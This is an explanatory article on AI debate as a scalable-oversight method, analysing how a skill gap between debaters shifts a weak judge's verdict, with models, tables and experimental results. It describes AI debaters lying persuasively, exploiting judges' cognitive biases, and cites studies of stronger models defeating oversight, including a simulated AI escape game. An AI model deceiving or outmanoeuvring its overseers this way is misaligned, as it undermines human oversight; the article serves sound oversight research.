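# Unequal Debaters in AI Debate: Judge Bias and the Neutral Verdict

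## How AI debate works and why it assumes equal debaters

AI debate is a method from scalable oversight, the field that studies how a weaker overseer can supervise an AI system that knows more or can do more. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI model, reads the exchange and decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and later versions build on theirs.

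AI debate is meant to get past a limit in training on human approval. People can train a system by demonstrating a task or, if they cannot do it themselves, by scoring the system's attempts. For example, someone who cannot program a robot to do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. Scoring fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the scorer to notice. In a debate, a second system has a reason to point out the flaw, the first system replies, and the dispute narrows until it reaches something the judge can check. Irving told Quanta Magazine that the idea grew out of work on breaking complex questions into smaller ones that a language model could answer honestly.

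The method therefore assumes a difference in capability or information between the debaters and the judge (the judge gap), but it does not allow for a difference in skill between the two debaters (the debater gap).

### The protocol

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
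4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The last step makes the game zero-sum, so neither debater gains by letting the other's false claim pass. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. They intend the game mainly as a training procedure in which the debaters learn from the verdicts. A finished system can then state its answer at step 2 and skip the argument. Most experiments change step 2 by assigning one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so that every debate has a side that ought to lose.

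In one example from the 2018 proposal, two debaters argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Both can see the photograph, but the judge cannot. The debaters may say anything, true or false, and each may reveal the true colour of one pixel during the debate. Alice answers honestly that it is a cat, and Bob answers that it is a dog. Alice marks a small rectangle and says the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob cannot concede this, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also put green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob must now explain those spots too, in a way that fits whatever surrounds them. The argument narrows to a single pixel whose colour they dispute. Bob runs out of plausible explanations, and Alice reveals the pixel. The judge, who has seen only that pixel, rules for the cat. Alice receives the reward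 and Bob loses the same amount.

Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018) adds that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. Informal play among colleagues is weak evidence, and using a photograph favors the honest player, because every dispute about it can be settled by a fact that neither side can fake.

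### Lying, refuting and the comparison with PSPACE

The proposal rests on a conjecture by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The photograph example makes this plausible, because Bob has to make a false claim fit everything else in the picture, while Alice only has to find one place where it does not fit. If the conjecture holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing strategy alone). They regard whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

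*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) restates the assumption as telling the truth being easier for the agent than lying. It leaves open whether this holds beyond easily checked facts, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The original assumption compares a liar with the opponent who must refute the lie, while the restatement compares lying with telling the truth for the same debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found support for the restatement. On reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, a given language model persuaded the judge more often when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive models. But an advantage for truth between equal debaters does not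 establish that a weak honest debater can refute a strong liar.

The theoretical case comes from computational complexity, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater supplies a candidate solution x and H merely checks it, the reach extends to the class NP. Now add an opponent who replies with y. Alice wins a question q if

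∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is a statement x for which H rules in her favour whatever Bob replies. Every further round adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the questions that debate can settle are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

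Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle a hard problem. Alice states how many primes lie below 2ⁿ and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts must be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob chooses again, and after n splits a single number remains. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that number for primality. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem that efficient debate can decide, the number of queries such a judge needs to make to the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

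All of this assumes optimal play, but training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that a human judge could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that learning should be at the centre of any study of scalable oversight.

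The formula also assumes that Bob can find whatever reply he needs, because "for every y" covers every possible reply, including those he would not think of. Suppose that in the prime-counting debate Alice lies, only one half-count is false at each split, and Bob cannot count primes. He has to guess which half is false, with a one-in-two chance of being right each time. If he guesses wrong once, Alice has a true count to defend for the rest of the debate, and she wins. Over 20 splits, Bob exposes the lie in about one debate in a million. In the others, the half-counts add up, the last number passes its test, and the judge accepts a false total without making a mistake.

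### Why the debaters come out equal

Optimal play rules out this Bob, because two debaters who always find the best reply cannot differ in skill. But the theory needs somewhat less than equality. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines games in which the debater with the correct answer has a strategy that secures the larger expected reward whatever the opponent does, and can compute that strategy within a set time limit. Extra computing power doesn't help a liar against this strategy, but an honest debater too weak to carry it out loses the guarantee. Since nobody knows beforehand which side will be honest, the designer has to make both sides strong enough, and the obvious way to do so is to make them the same.

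In self-play, the system debates a copy of itself, with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) producing both sides. Irving and colleagues say that debate needs debaters of roughly matched strength, because a debater who is too strong may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They offer shared weights as the remedy. Self-play also keeps the debaters matched as training goes on, since both use the same updated weights.

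Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the mathematical version. Once the debaters have chosen answers a₁ and a₂, the argument that follows is a zero-sum game with a definite value v(a₁, a₂), the payoff to the first debater when both argue as well as possible. If the rules treat the debaters alike and chance decides who speaks first, then

v(a₂, a₁) = −v(a₁, a₂).

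If two equally skilled debaters swap answers, their expected payoffs swap too, so the expected result depends only on the answers they defend. That result may still favour the false answer if that answer is easier to defend before this judge. Equal skill therefore doesn't guarantee a true verdict, but it does prevent a difference in skill from deciding the verdict.

Real systems only approximate this. Speaking order alone can matter a great deal, as the one machine experiment in the 2018 proposal shows. The judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When it was given six random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater declared their digits in advance and took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Both debaters used the same search procedure, so neither was more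 skilled. But in a harder version, with four pixels and a liar that could change its answer, the honest debater won 51.0% of debates when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. Irving and colleagues propose having the debaters speak simultaneously, or holding two debates with the order reversed in the second.

No practical system can play optimally, and Irving and colleagues know of no theory that predicts self-play training should settle near optimal play. They imagine a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. Whichever debater started lying again would then win for a while.

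Researchers have also assumed equal debaters in their measurements. Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy as the judge's accuracy over debates between two copies of the same model. They also match different models against each other, but they use those debates to rate how persuasive each model is.

### From a winner to a probability

If the judge can only name a winner, a debater who is behind might gamble on a misleading argument, because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. Players who are behind in the board game Go start risky fights for the same reason. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give one debater any score between −1 and 1 and give the other the negative of that score.

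The judge can supply such a score by reporting a probability. If the judge's final probability that Alice's answer is correct is p, Alice can receive p and Bob 1 − p. Kovařík and Carey instead reward each debater according to how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer is. If Alice argues yes on a yes-or-no question, she receives 2p − 1 and Bob receives 1 − 2p. A judge who finishes at 80% gives them 0.6 and −0.6, and one who finishes at 50% gives both zero, so a judge can decline to pick a side. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes a related design, in which a debate can go undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing argument.

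A judge's stated probability is useful only if it matches what the judge believes. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) scored their human judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Under this rule, judges score best on average when they report what they believe. A judge who believes an answer at 70% but reports 90% scores 0.36 points more than with an honest report if the answer is right and 1.58 points less if it is wrong, an average loss of about 0.22 points.

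Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to its answer, so the reward was not quite zero-sum. At 50/50, each debater scores −1, for a total of −2. At 90/10, they score about −0.15 and −3.32, for a total of −3.47. Each debater still scores higher when the judge favors its answer, but their combined score is highest when the judge is undecided.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when they asked it directly for probabilities as a judge. So they trained it further on human verdicts and measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to each debater's name. To train the debaters, they generated two alternative speeches at each turn, played the debates out to the end, and rewarded each speech with the judge's average final confidence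 in that side. They also tried the logarithm of the confidence and its log-odds as rewards, but debaters trained on those won only 41% and 42% of their debates, respectively, against debaters trained on the confidence itself. During training, the judge's accuracy on debates between copies of the same debater rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters' reward never depended on which answer was correct.

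### Consultancy, the usual baseline

Judge accuracy in debate means little unless we know how accurate the judge would be with a single adviser. For this comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer, with no opponent, and the judge may ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people score a model's outputs. If the scorers cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

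When skilled humans argued, Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was also markedly worse than the human debaters at producing evidence and answering its opponents. Khan and colleagues used a later model and did find a gap. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. In their experiments, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

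How much debate appears to help depends on the baseline it is compared with. Arnesen and colleagues measured 68% accuracy when the judge heard one consultant and 75% when it read two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer without seeing the other's case. Full debate reached 77%. Seeing both cases therefore accounted for seven of the nine percentage points gained over a single consultant, and the debaters' replies to each other added only two. In theory, debate helps because debaters refute each other, so this result fits the theory poorly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses open consultancy, where the model defends its own solution. Such a consultant is wrong only as often as the model is, so the results are not directly comparable with those for assigned answers.

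Debate also becomes roughly the same as consultancy when one side has nothing useful to say. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Debate between exact copies is the opposite extreme, where the theory gives some reason to read the verdict as a judgment on the answers. Other debates fall between these extremes because both sides argue competently but one has a better model, training or information. When that side wins, the verdict could mean that its answer was better supported, or only that it was the better debater.

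## What makes debaters unequal and how it shifts the verdict

Three numbers describe the abilities in a debate, one for each debater and one for the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which analyses two AI advisers and a judge, writes them as κ₁, κ₂ and κⱼ. Each number determines how often that participant would pick the correct answer alone. The debater gap is the distance between κ₁ and κ₂, and the judge gap is the distance from κⱼ up to the debaters. The paper's basic assumption is that the judge is less capable than the better debater, and a stronger version is that the judge is less capable than both. Neither version requires κ₁ and κ₂ to be equal, and the basic one allows the judge to be more capable than the weaker debater.

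The judge gap can change while the debater gap stays at zero. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology, and varied only the judge. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The paper summarizes earlier work as showing that debate helps only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge does, unless they have information that the judge lacks. This condition concerns the judge gap, so even two perfectly matched debaters can fail to meet it.

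### What a 400-point gap measures

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, report a figure that readers could easily mistake for a result about unequal debaters. They treat oversight as a contest between a Guard, which tries to oversee, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. They give each model an Elo rating in each role. If the two ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

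P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Only the difference between the ratings matters. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%.

In Engels and colleagues' debate game, the judge is the Guard and both debaters are Houdinis. The experiment pairs each Guard model with each Houdini model, which argues both sides, so the debater gap is zero. After three rounds, the judge picks a side without seeing the source text. On three of the four sets of questions, judges' ratings rose with their general ability while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' ratings to stay flat because debate is adversarial. A more capable model lies more convincingly, but it also rebuts the lie more convincingly when it argues the other side.

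Engels and colleagues then estimate how often oversight would succeed if trusted weaker models oversaw stronger ones step by step. When the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer, the estimate is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites the debate figure as the highest of the four, but it is barely better than guessing. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time in debate, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

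The 400 points also measure general ability rather than debating skill. They come from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers, and they separate the overseer from the system it oversees. The 51.7% therefore doesn't measure what happens when one debater is much better than the other.

### Kinds of debater gap

The most obvious advantage one debater can have is persuasive skill, which can differ even when both debaters know the same facts and have equally defensible answers. Some of that skill is clear explanation, but some of it exploits the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided in 121 of 196 trials (62%) with a debater who used an argument aimed at a cognitive bias.

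Debaters can also differ in knowledge. Kovařík and Carey normally let both debaters see all of w, the world the question is about, but they suggest an extension in which each debater receives its own partial observation, I₁(w) or I₂(w). A debater who hasn't seen a fact can't cite it and may not notice when the opponent misreports it. Experimenters often hide a source text from the judge so that the judge knows less than the debaters. Hiding the text from one debater as well would create a similar gap between the debaters.

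Two debaters who run the same program can differ in ability if one has a larger computing budget. Kovařík and Carey propose modelling unequal ability this way, for example by giving each debater a different number of trial runs in Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many possible continuations before choosing a move. The debater with fewer trial runs looks less far ahead, so it is more likely to miss a rebuttal that exists. Bob had an extreme form of this disadvantage in the prime-counting debate.

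The side a debater defends can also matter, in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, one answer may be easier to defend, whoever defends it. If that answer is the correct one, the difference is the truth advantage. Second, a particular debater may argue better for one answer than for the other because it believes that answer or knows more of the arguments for it. This is a debater gap, and it reverses when the debaters swap sides.

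A large difference in general ability does not always produce a debater gap. Engels and colleagues model skill at a game as flat until a player has the minimum general ability needed to play, then rising linearly with ability, then flat again once more ability brings no benefit. For example, two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses always draw, however far apart they are on other tasks. They found this pattern in a simple counting game played by programs that language models had written. If debating skill follows the same curve, a leaderboard is a poor guide to the debater gap, because two models 200 points apart on it could be evenly matched on an easy question and far apart on a hard one.

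### Why copies of one model can be unequal

Self-play removes differences in training and computing power, but not those that come from the side each copy of the model has to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured one of these differences in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*.

The researchers began with 300 questions that have no agreed correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One asks whether a scientist should continue a project after realizing that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer. This left 145 questions on which each model had a "belief" only in the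 sense that it gave a stable answer when asked directly.

Every model then debated every other model, arguing both sides of each question before the same judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To separate the effect of belief, Carro and colleagues treated each model as two competitors, one arguing for what the model believed and one arguing against it, and fitted a rating to each. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, but the size of the difference varied. When the debaters spoke in turn, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had almost the same rating when defending their beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 finished well behind overall because its rating fell much more when it argued against its beliefs.

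Carro and colleagues matched only different models, so they did not show directly that two copies of a model are unequal, but this is easy to infer. The copies share the same beliefs, so when they take opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, one has to argue against what the model believes. The honest copy gains if the belief is correct, but the lying copy gains if it is false, which is when the model most needs correcting.

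The ratings may also reflect the judge's own beliefs. Language models often agree with each other about moral dilemmas, and the judge was a language model too. When the same question was debated again by different debaters, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that its beliefs mattered. A debater arguing for its own belief may therefore often have been arguing for the judge's belief as well. In that case, part of the measured effect comes from the judge already favoring the answer rather than from the debater's skill.

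A second comparison supports this doubt. Carro and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of the same question. It usually rated the argument against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though debaters won less often on that side. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one does not hold takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments. The results don't strictly contradict each other, though, because the two judges were different models and GPT-5-chat saw single arguments outside the debate.

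Speaking order is another source of inequality between copies. When debaters take turns, the second has read the first's latest argument and gets the last word. Carro and colleagues held 290 such debates for each pair of models, with each model opening half of them. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145, but the second speaker won far more than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, or five of the six. Copies would presumably face the same effect, because it comes from the format. Simultaneous statements, which Irving and colleagues proposed, avoid it.

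### A model of skill and truth

A small model shows how a debater gap and a truth advantage combine. It is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has fitted it to debate data. It starts from the Elo formula, written in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of winning). On that scale, one unit is 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, and multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model says that the correct side wins with probability

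P(correct side wins) = s(t + d), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the truth advantage and d is the honest debater's lead in skill, which is negative when the honest debater is weaker. When the debaters are equally skilled, d = 0, so t can be calculated from the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues measured accuracies of 76% for AI judges and 88% for human judges, which correspond to t of roughly 1.2 and 2.0. The model therefore accounts for the difference between judges through t, since the same debaters can have a larger truth advantage before a better judge.

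Suppose that t = 1 and that a coin toss decides which debater defends the correct answer.

| Debater gap | In Elo points | Accuracy if the stronger debater is honest | Accuracy if the stronger debater is dishonest | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 174 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 347 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 521 | 98% | 12% | 55% |

At a gap of 1, a stronger liar's extra skill cancels the truth advantage, and each side wins half the time. At a gap of 2, the stronger liar wins almost three debates in four. Mean accuracy falls more slowly because the strong debater is honest half the time. It still falls because an honest debater wins 73% of debates at equal skill, so being stronger can add at most 27 points, while being weaker can remove up to 73.

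Gaps of this size occur between real models. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, o3 was rated 199 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about 1.15 units. With t = 1, o3 would win 54% of the debates in which it defended the wrong answer. Their questions had no correct answers, so this figure only illustrates the size of the gap and does not predict how o3 would do on factual questions.

The mean also doesn't show how much a verdict's reliability depends on which debater won. At a gap of 2, the stronger debater wins 84% of debates, but its answer is correct in only 57% of those. When the weaker debater wins, its answer is correct 85% of the time. A judge who knew which debater was stronger should therefore trust a win by the weaker debater far more than a win by the stronger one. When the debaters are equal, the winning answer is correct 73% of the time, whichever debater wins.

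Assigning sides by coin toss also matters. If the stronger debater tended to defend the correct answer, inequality could help accuracy. At a gap of 2, the stronger debater would have to defend the correct answer in about 68% of debates to bring accuracy back to the 73% that equal debaters achieve. Arranging this would require already knowing most of the answers.

### Where the model breaks down

In the model, t is the same for every question, a debater is equally skilled on either side, the effects of skill and truth add together, and the judge always names a winner. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and the conclusion changes when some of them fail.

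Questions differ in how easy they are to debate honestly. If t is 3 for half of the questions and −1 for the other half, the average is still 1, but equal debaters produce 61% accuracy instead of 73%. A skill gap of 2 raises this to 63%, so inequality helps slightly on average. A large skill gap pulls accuracy toward 50%, which lowers it on questions where the truth is easy to defend but raises it where the false answer is easier to defend. On those harder questions, a stronger honest debater can win debates that an equally matched one would usually lose. The claim that unequal debaters make verdicts less accurate therefore depends on the truth having an advantage on most questions.

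The evidence on that point is mixed. Khan and colleagues found a truth advantage on questions about stories. In the 2026 experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides, Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss the debate. When the judges on a panel were all alike, a lone judge with the correct answer switched to the wrong one more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the correct one. This suggests a negative t, though it concerns persuasion between judges after the debate, and the pattern reversed when the panels were diverse. Engels and colleagues warn that some positions may be easier to argue, for reasons unrelated to truth.

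The assumption that a debater is equally skilled on either side fails if debaters argue better for what they believe. One fix is to add a term b when the honest debater's side matches its belief and subtract b when it does not. With two copies of one model, t = 1 and b = 0.5, accuracy is 82% on questions where the model's belief is correct and 62% where it is false. The value 0.5 is invented, but the direction of the effect follows from the 2025 ratings.

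### Feature debate

In feature debate, a simplified game that Kovařík and Carey analyse, the truth advantage can be derived from the structure of a question instead of assumed. A world is an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and the question asks for the value of some function f of them. Each debater states an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge knows the prior probability of each world and updates correctly on every feature revealed, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. The judge's final belief is the expected value of f given the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins.

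Neither debater lies about a feature in this game, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. Debaters can deceive only by choosing what to reveal. Both know the whole world and argue optimally, so the basic game has no debater gap.

When the pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the answer, the game supports the additive form of the model above. Each revealed feature then moves the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, and the final belief in log-odds is

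prior + (evidence revealed for the answer) − (evidence revealed against it).

Suppose the judge starts undecided, the honest debater can present evidence worth 3 units, and the liar can present 2. The judge finishes at 1, assigning a 73% probability to the correct answer. If a less able honest debater misses an argument worth 2 units, the judge finishes at −1, or 27%. These two cases correspond to t = 1 with d = 0 and d = −2. The percentages equal the honest debater's chance of winning only if the judge chooses each answer with the probability they assign to it.

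In many debates, though, the arguments are not independent, because one may be useless without the others. Kovařík and Carey's example is a conjunction, a claim that is true only if all its parts are. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether the first K features are all 1. If they are, the honest debater has to reveal all K to prove it, while the liar just reveals irrelevant features.

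With K = 10, the judge's belief in the true answer starts at 1 in 1,024. It is only 3% after five relevant features, then reaches 25% after eight, 50% after nine and 100% after ten. An honest debater therefore loses with eight turns, ties with nine and wins with ten, even though the liar makes only irrelevant statements. If one of the ten features is 0 instead, the honest debater defends the opposite answer and wins with a single statement. The truth advantage here therefore depends on which answer is true.

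A conjunction also magnifies small weaknesses. Suppose that the honest debater has ten turns but finds each of the ten features with a probability of only 90%. It finds all ten in 35% of debates and wins. It misses exactly one in 39%, which leaves the judge at 50%, and it misses more in the remaining 26% and loses. The additive model cannot describe this, because the tenth statement is worth far more than the first. (If the question is whether the number of 1s among the features is odd, an exclusive-or, even nine statements leave the judge exactly where they started.)

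Kovařík and Carey prove that debate finds the truth if f depends on no more than N features, since either debater can then reveal everything relevant without help. However skilled its opponent is, the honest debater only needs to find every relevant feature in the turns available. This is more hopeful than the log-odds model, in which a sufficiently skilled liar always wins. But the result depends on there being enough turns, and distracting evidence can use those up.

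To show how, they attach a rare problem and an equally rare solution to a question. The value of f drops to 0 if a feature x equals exactly 1, unless another feature y also equals exactly 1. Both events are so improbable that the judge's initial estimate ignores them. In the world under debate, x and y are both 1, so the problem exists but is already solved. When the liar reveals x, the judge's estimate falls to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn revealing y to restore it.

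A question can have many such traps, and some can take longer to answer than to set. If the original question needs K statements and the liar has m traps that each take k replies, the honest debater needs K + km turns. With five statements and four traps that take three replies each, the honest debater needs 17 turns instead of five, while the liar needs only four. If the debate stops before the honest debater has finished, the judge is left with an impression that the missing replies would have corrected.

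A skill gap between debaters would probably do the most damage through distraction, although Kovařík and Carey do not calculate this. In the conjunction case, the liar needs no skill to stay off the subject, but distractions have to be found, and a more skilled liar finds more of them. A less skilled honest debater may also fail to find y, and the judge would then mistake a solved problem for a fatal one.

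Kovařík and Carey discuss unequal debaters only briefly, among the complications their model leaves out. They expect stronger debaters to win even when the situation favors the weaker opponent, which corresponds to a skill gap larger than t in the log-odds model. Like Irving and colleagues, they also expect a losing debater to gamble, in this case by deliberately complicating the debate. The log-odds model does not cover such gambling because it treats skill as fixed and does not let debaters choose how much risk to take.

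## Experiments that match stronger debaters against weaker ones

Most headline accuracy figures come from self-play, where both debaters improve together. In cross-play, a model debates a different model, or a version of itself with different training or a different computing budget, so one debater can be stronger than the other. Researchers have mainly used cross-play to rate debaters, so they report how often each one won, not how often the winner was right.

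The claim that stronger debaters make judges more accurate therefore usually means that judges are more accurate when two copies of a strong model debate than when two copies of a weak model do. It doesn't cover debates between a strong model and a weak one.

### When both debaters improve

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They varied the debaters' skill without retraining the models. Some debaters used best-of-N sampling, writing up to 32 versions of each argument, from which another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Others rewrote their arguments in response to criticism from another model. Debaters could quote from the science-fiction stories, which the judge could not read, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text.

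After rating the debaters in cross-play, Khan and colleagues had each one debate a copy of itself on 400 new questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was more accurate when the copies had a higher rating. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88% when the debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that chose from 16 versions of each argument. Without a debate, AI judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between AI judges with no debate or story and those with the story.

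Human judges were also less accurate when Khan and colleagues gave them debates by weaker models, a version of Claude 2.1 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, than when the debaters were GPT-4-Turbo. Accuracy was about the same for the two weaker models, although AI judges had rated the Claude version 139 points above the GPT-3.5-Turbo version and only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. The comparison is rough because the questions differed from those in the main experiment. Khan and colleagues take the result as a sign that people and AI models find different things persuasive. If so, the gap between two debaters could be much larger or smaller with a human judge than with an AI judge.

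The way debaters used quotations helps explain the rise in accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo used mostly verified quotations, while weaker debaters made quotations up more often. Khan and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower in debates without quotations than in ordinary debates, and higher in debates with only quotations. Two skilled debaters therefore gave the judge more evidence it could trust, although the prose around that evidence tended to help the wrong side.

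Arnesen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a debater instead of selecting its best arguments. They used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on questions of the same kind. Judge accuracy was 4 points higher in debates between two copies of the debater after self-play training than in debates between two copies from before it. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story, so it too seems to have won partly by supplying evidence. Arnesen and colleagues report that an earlier attempt, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not significantly raise judge accuracy. It used reinforcement learning to train Claude for debates with one statement from each side.

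*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the pattern holds beyond questions about stories. Its nine sets of questions also covered mathematics, logic, science and images. In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four arguments.

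The judge reached more accurate verdicts with higher-rated debaters when it could not see the article. When it could see everything the debaters saw, the ratings were closer together and accuracy varied little between debaters. Choosing from four arguments raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly improve accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call these results weakly promising for debate and note that the effect was smaller than in the work on stories alone.

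A round-robin on grade-school mathematics problems found no benefit from more persuasive debaters. The experimenters generated a wrong answer and a false proof for each of 100 problems, then had seven models debate each other, with one statement per side. Four models served as judges, and none of the four resulting rankings followed mathematical ability. GPT-4o as judge ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first and GPT-4o fifth, and both Llama judges put GPT-4o last. The cross-table gives each model's win rate against each opponent, but not how often a model won with the wrong answer.

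Improving both debaters therefore seems to help when the judge is missing a text, because better debaters bring more of it into the debate. It has helped little or not at all in these experiments when the judge already has the whole problem and needs to follow the reasoning.

### When only one debater is stronger

Khan and colleagues' tournament provides the most useful figures on unequal debaters. Each pair debated 291 questions, then debated them again with the answers swapped. The tournament matched debaters with similar records, so most pairings were close. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, neither debater won more than 60% of the time in 29 of the 40 pairings, and the stronger debater won more than 70% of the time in five.

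A win rate alone doesn't show how accurate the judge was, but it does limit how accurate the judge could have been. Let a be the share of debates that the stronger debater wins when it defends the correct answer, and b the share it wins when it defends the wrong one. Its overall win rate is

w = (a + b)/2.

Since a cannot be more than 1, b must be at least 2w − 1. The judge is right when the stronger debater wins with the correct answer or loses with the wrong one, so mean accuracy is

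(a + 1 − b)/2,

which cannot be more than 1.5 − w. The table applies both limits to the five lopsided pairings.

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's win rate | Its lowest possible win rate with the wrong answer | Judge's highest possible mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one version | 86.5% | 73.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4 and 8 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 2 | 82.9% | 65.8% | 67.1% |
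| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | 81.9% | 63.8% | 68.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one version | 77.4% | 54.8% | 72.6% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 and 8 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | 72.5% | 45.0% | 77.5% |

Only the win rates come from Khan and colleagues. The limits assume that each win rate is an average over the two ways of assigning the answers to the debaters. Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate this way when they compare persuasiveness. They also say that the tournament produced 80 win rates, two for each pairing, and they print one for each pairing and judge.

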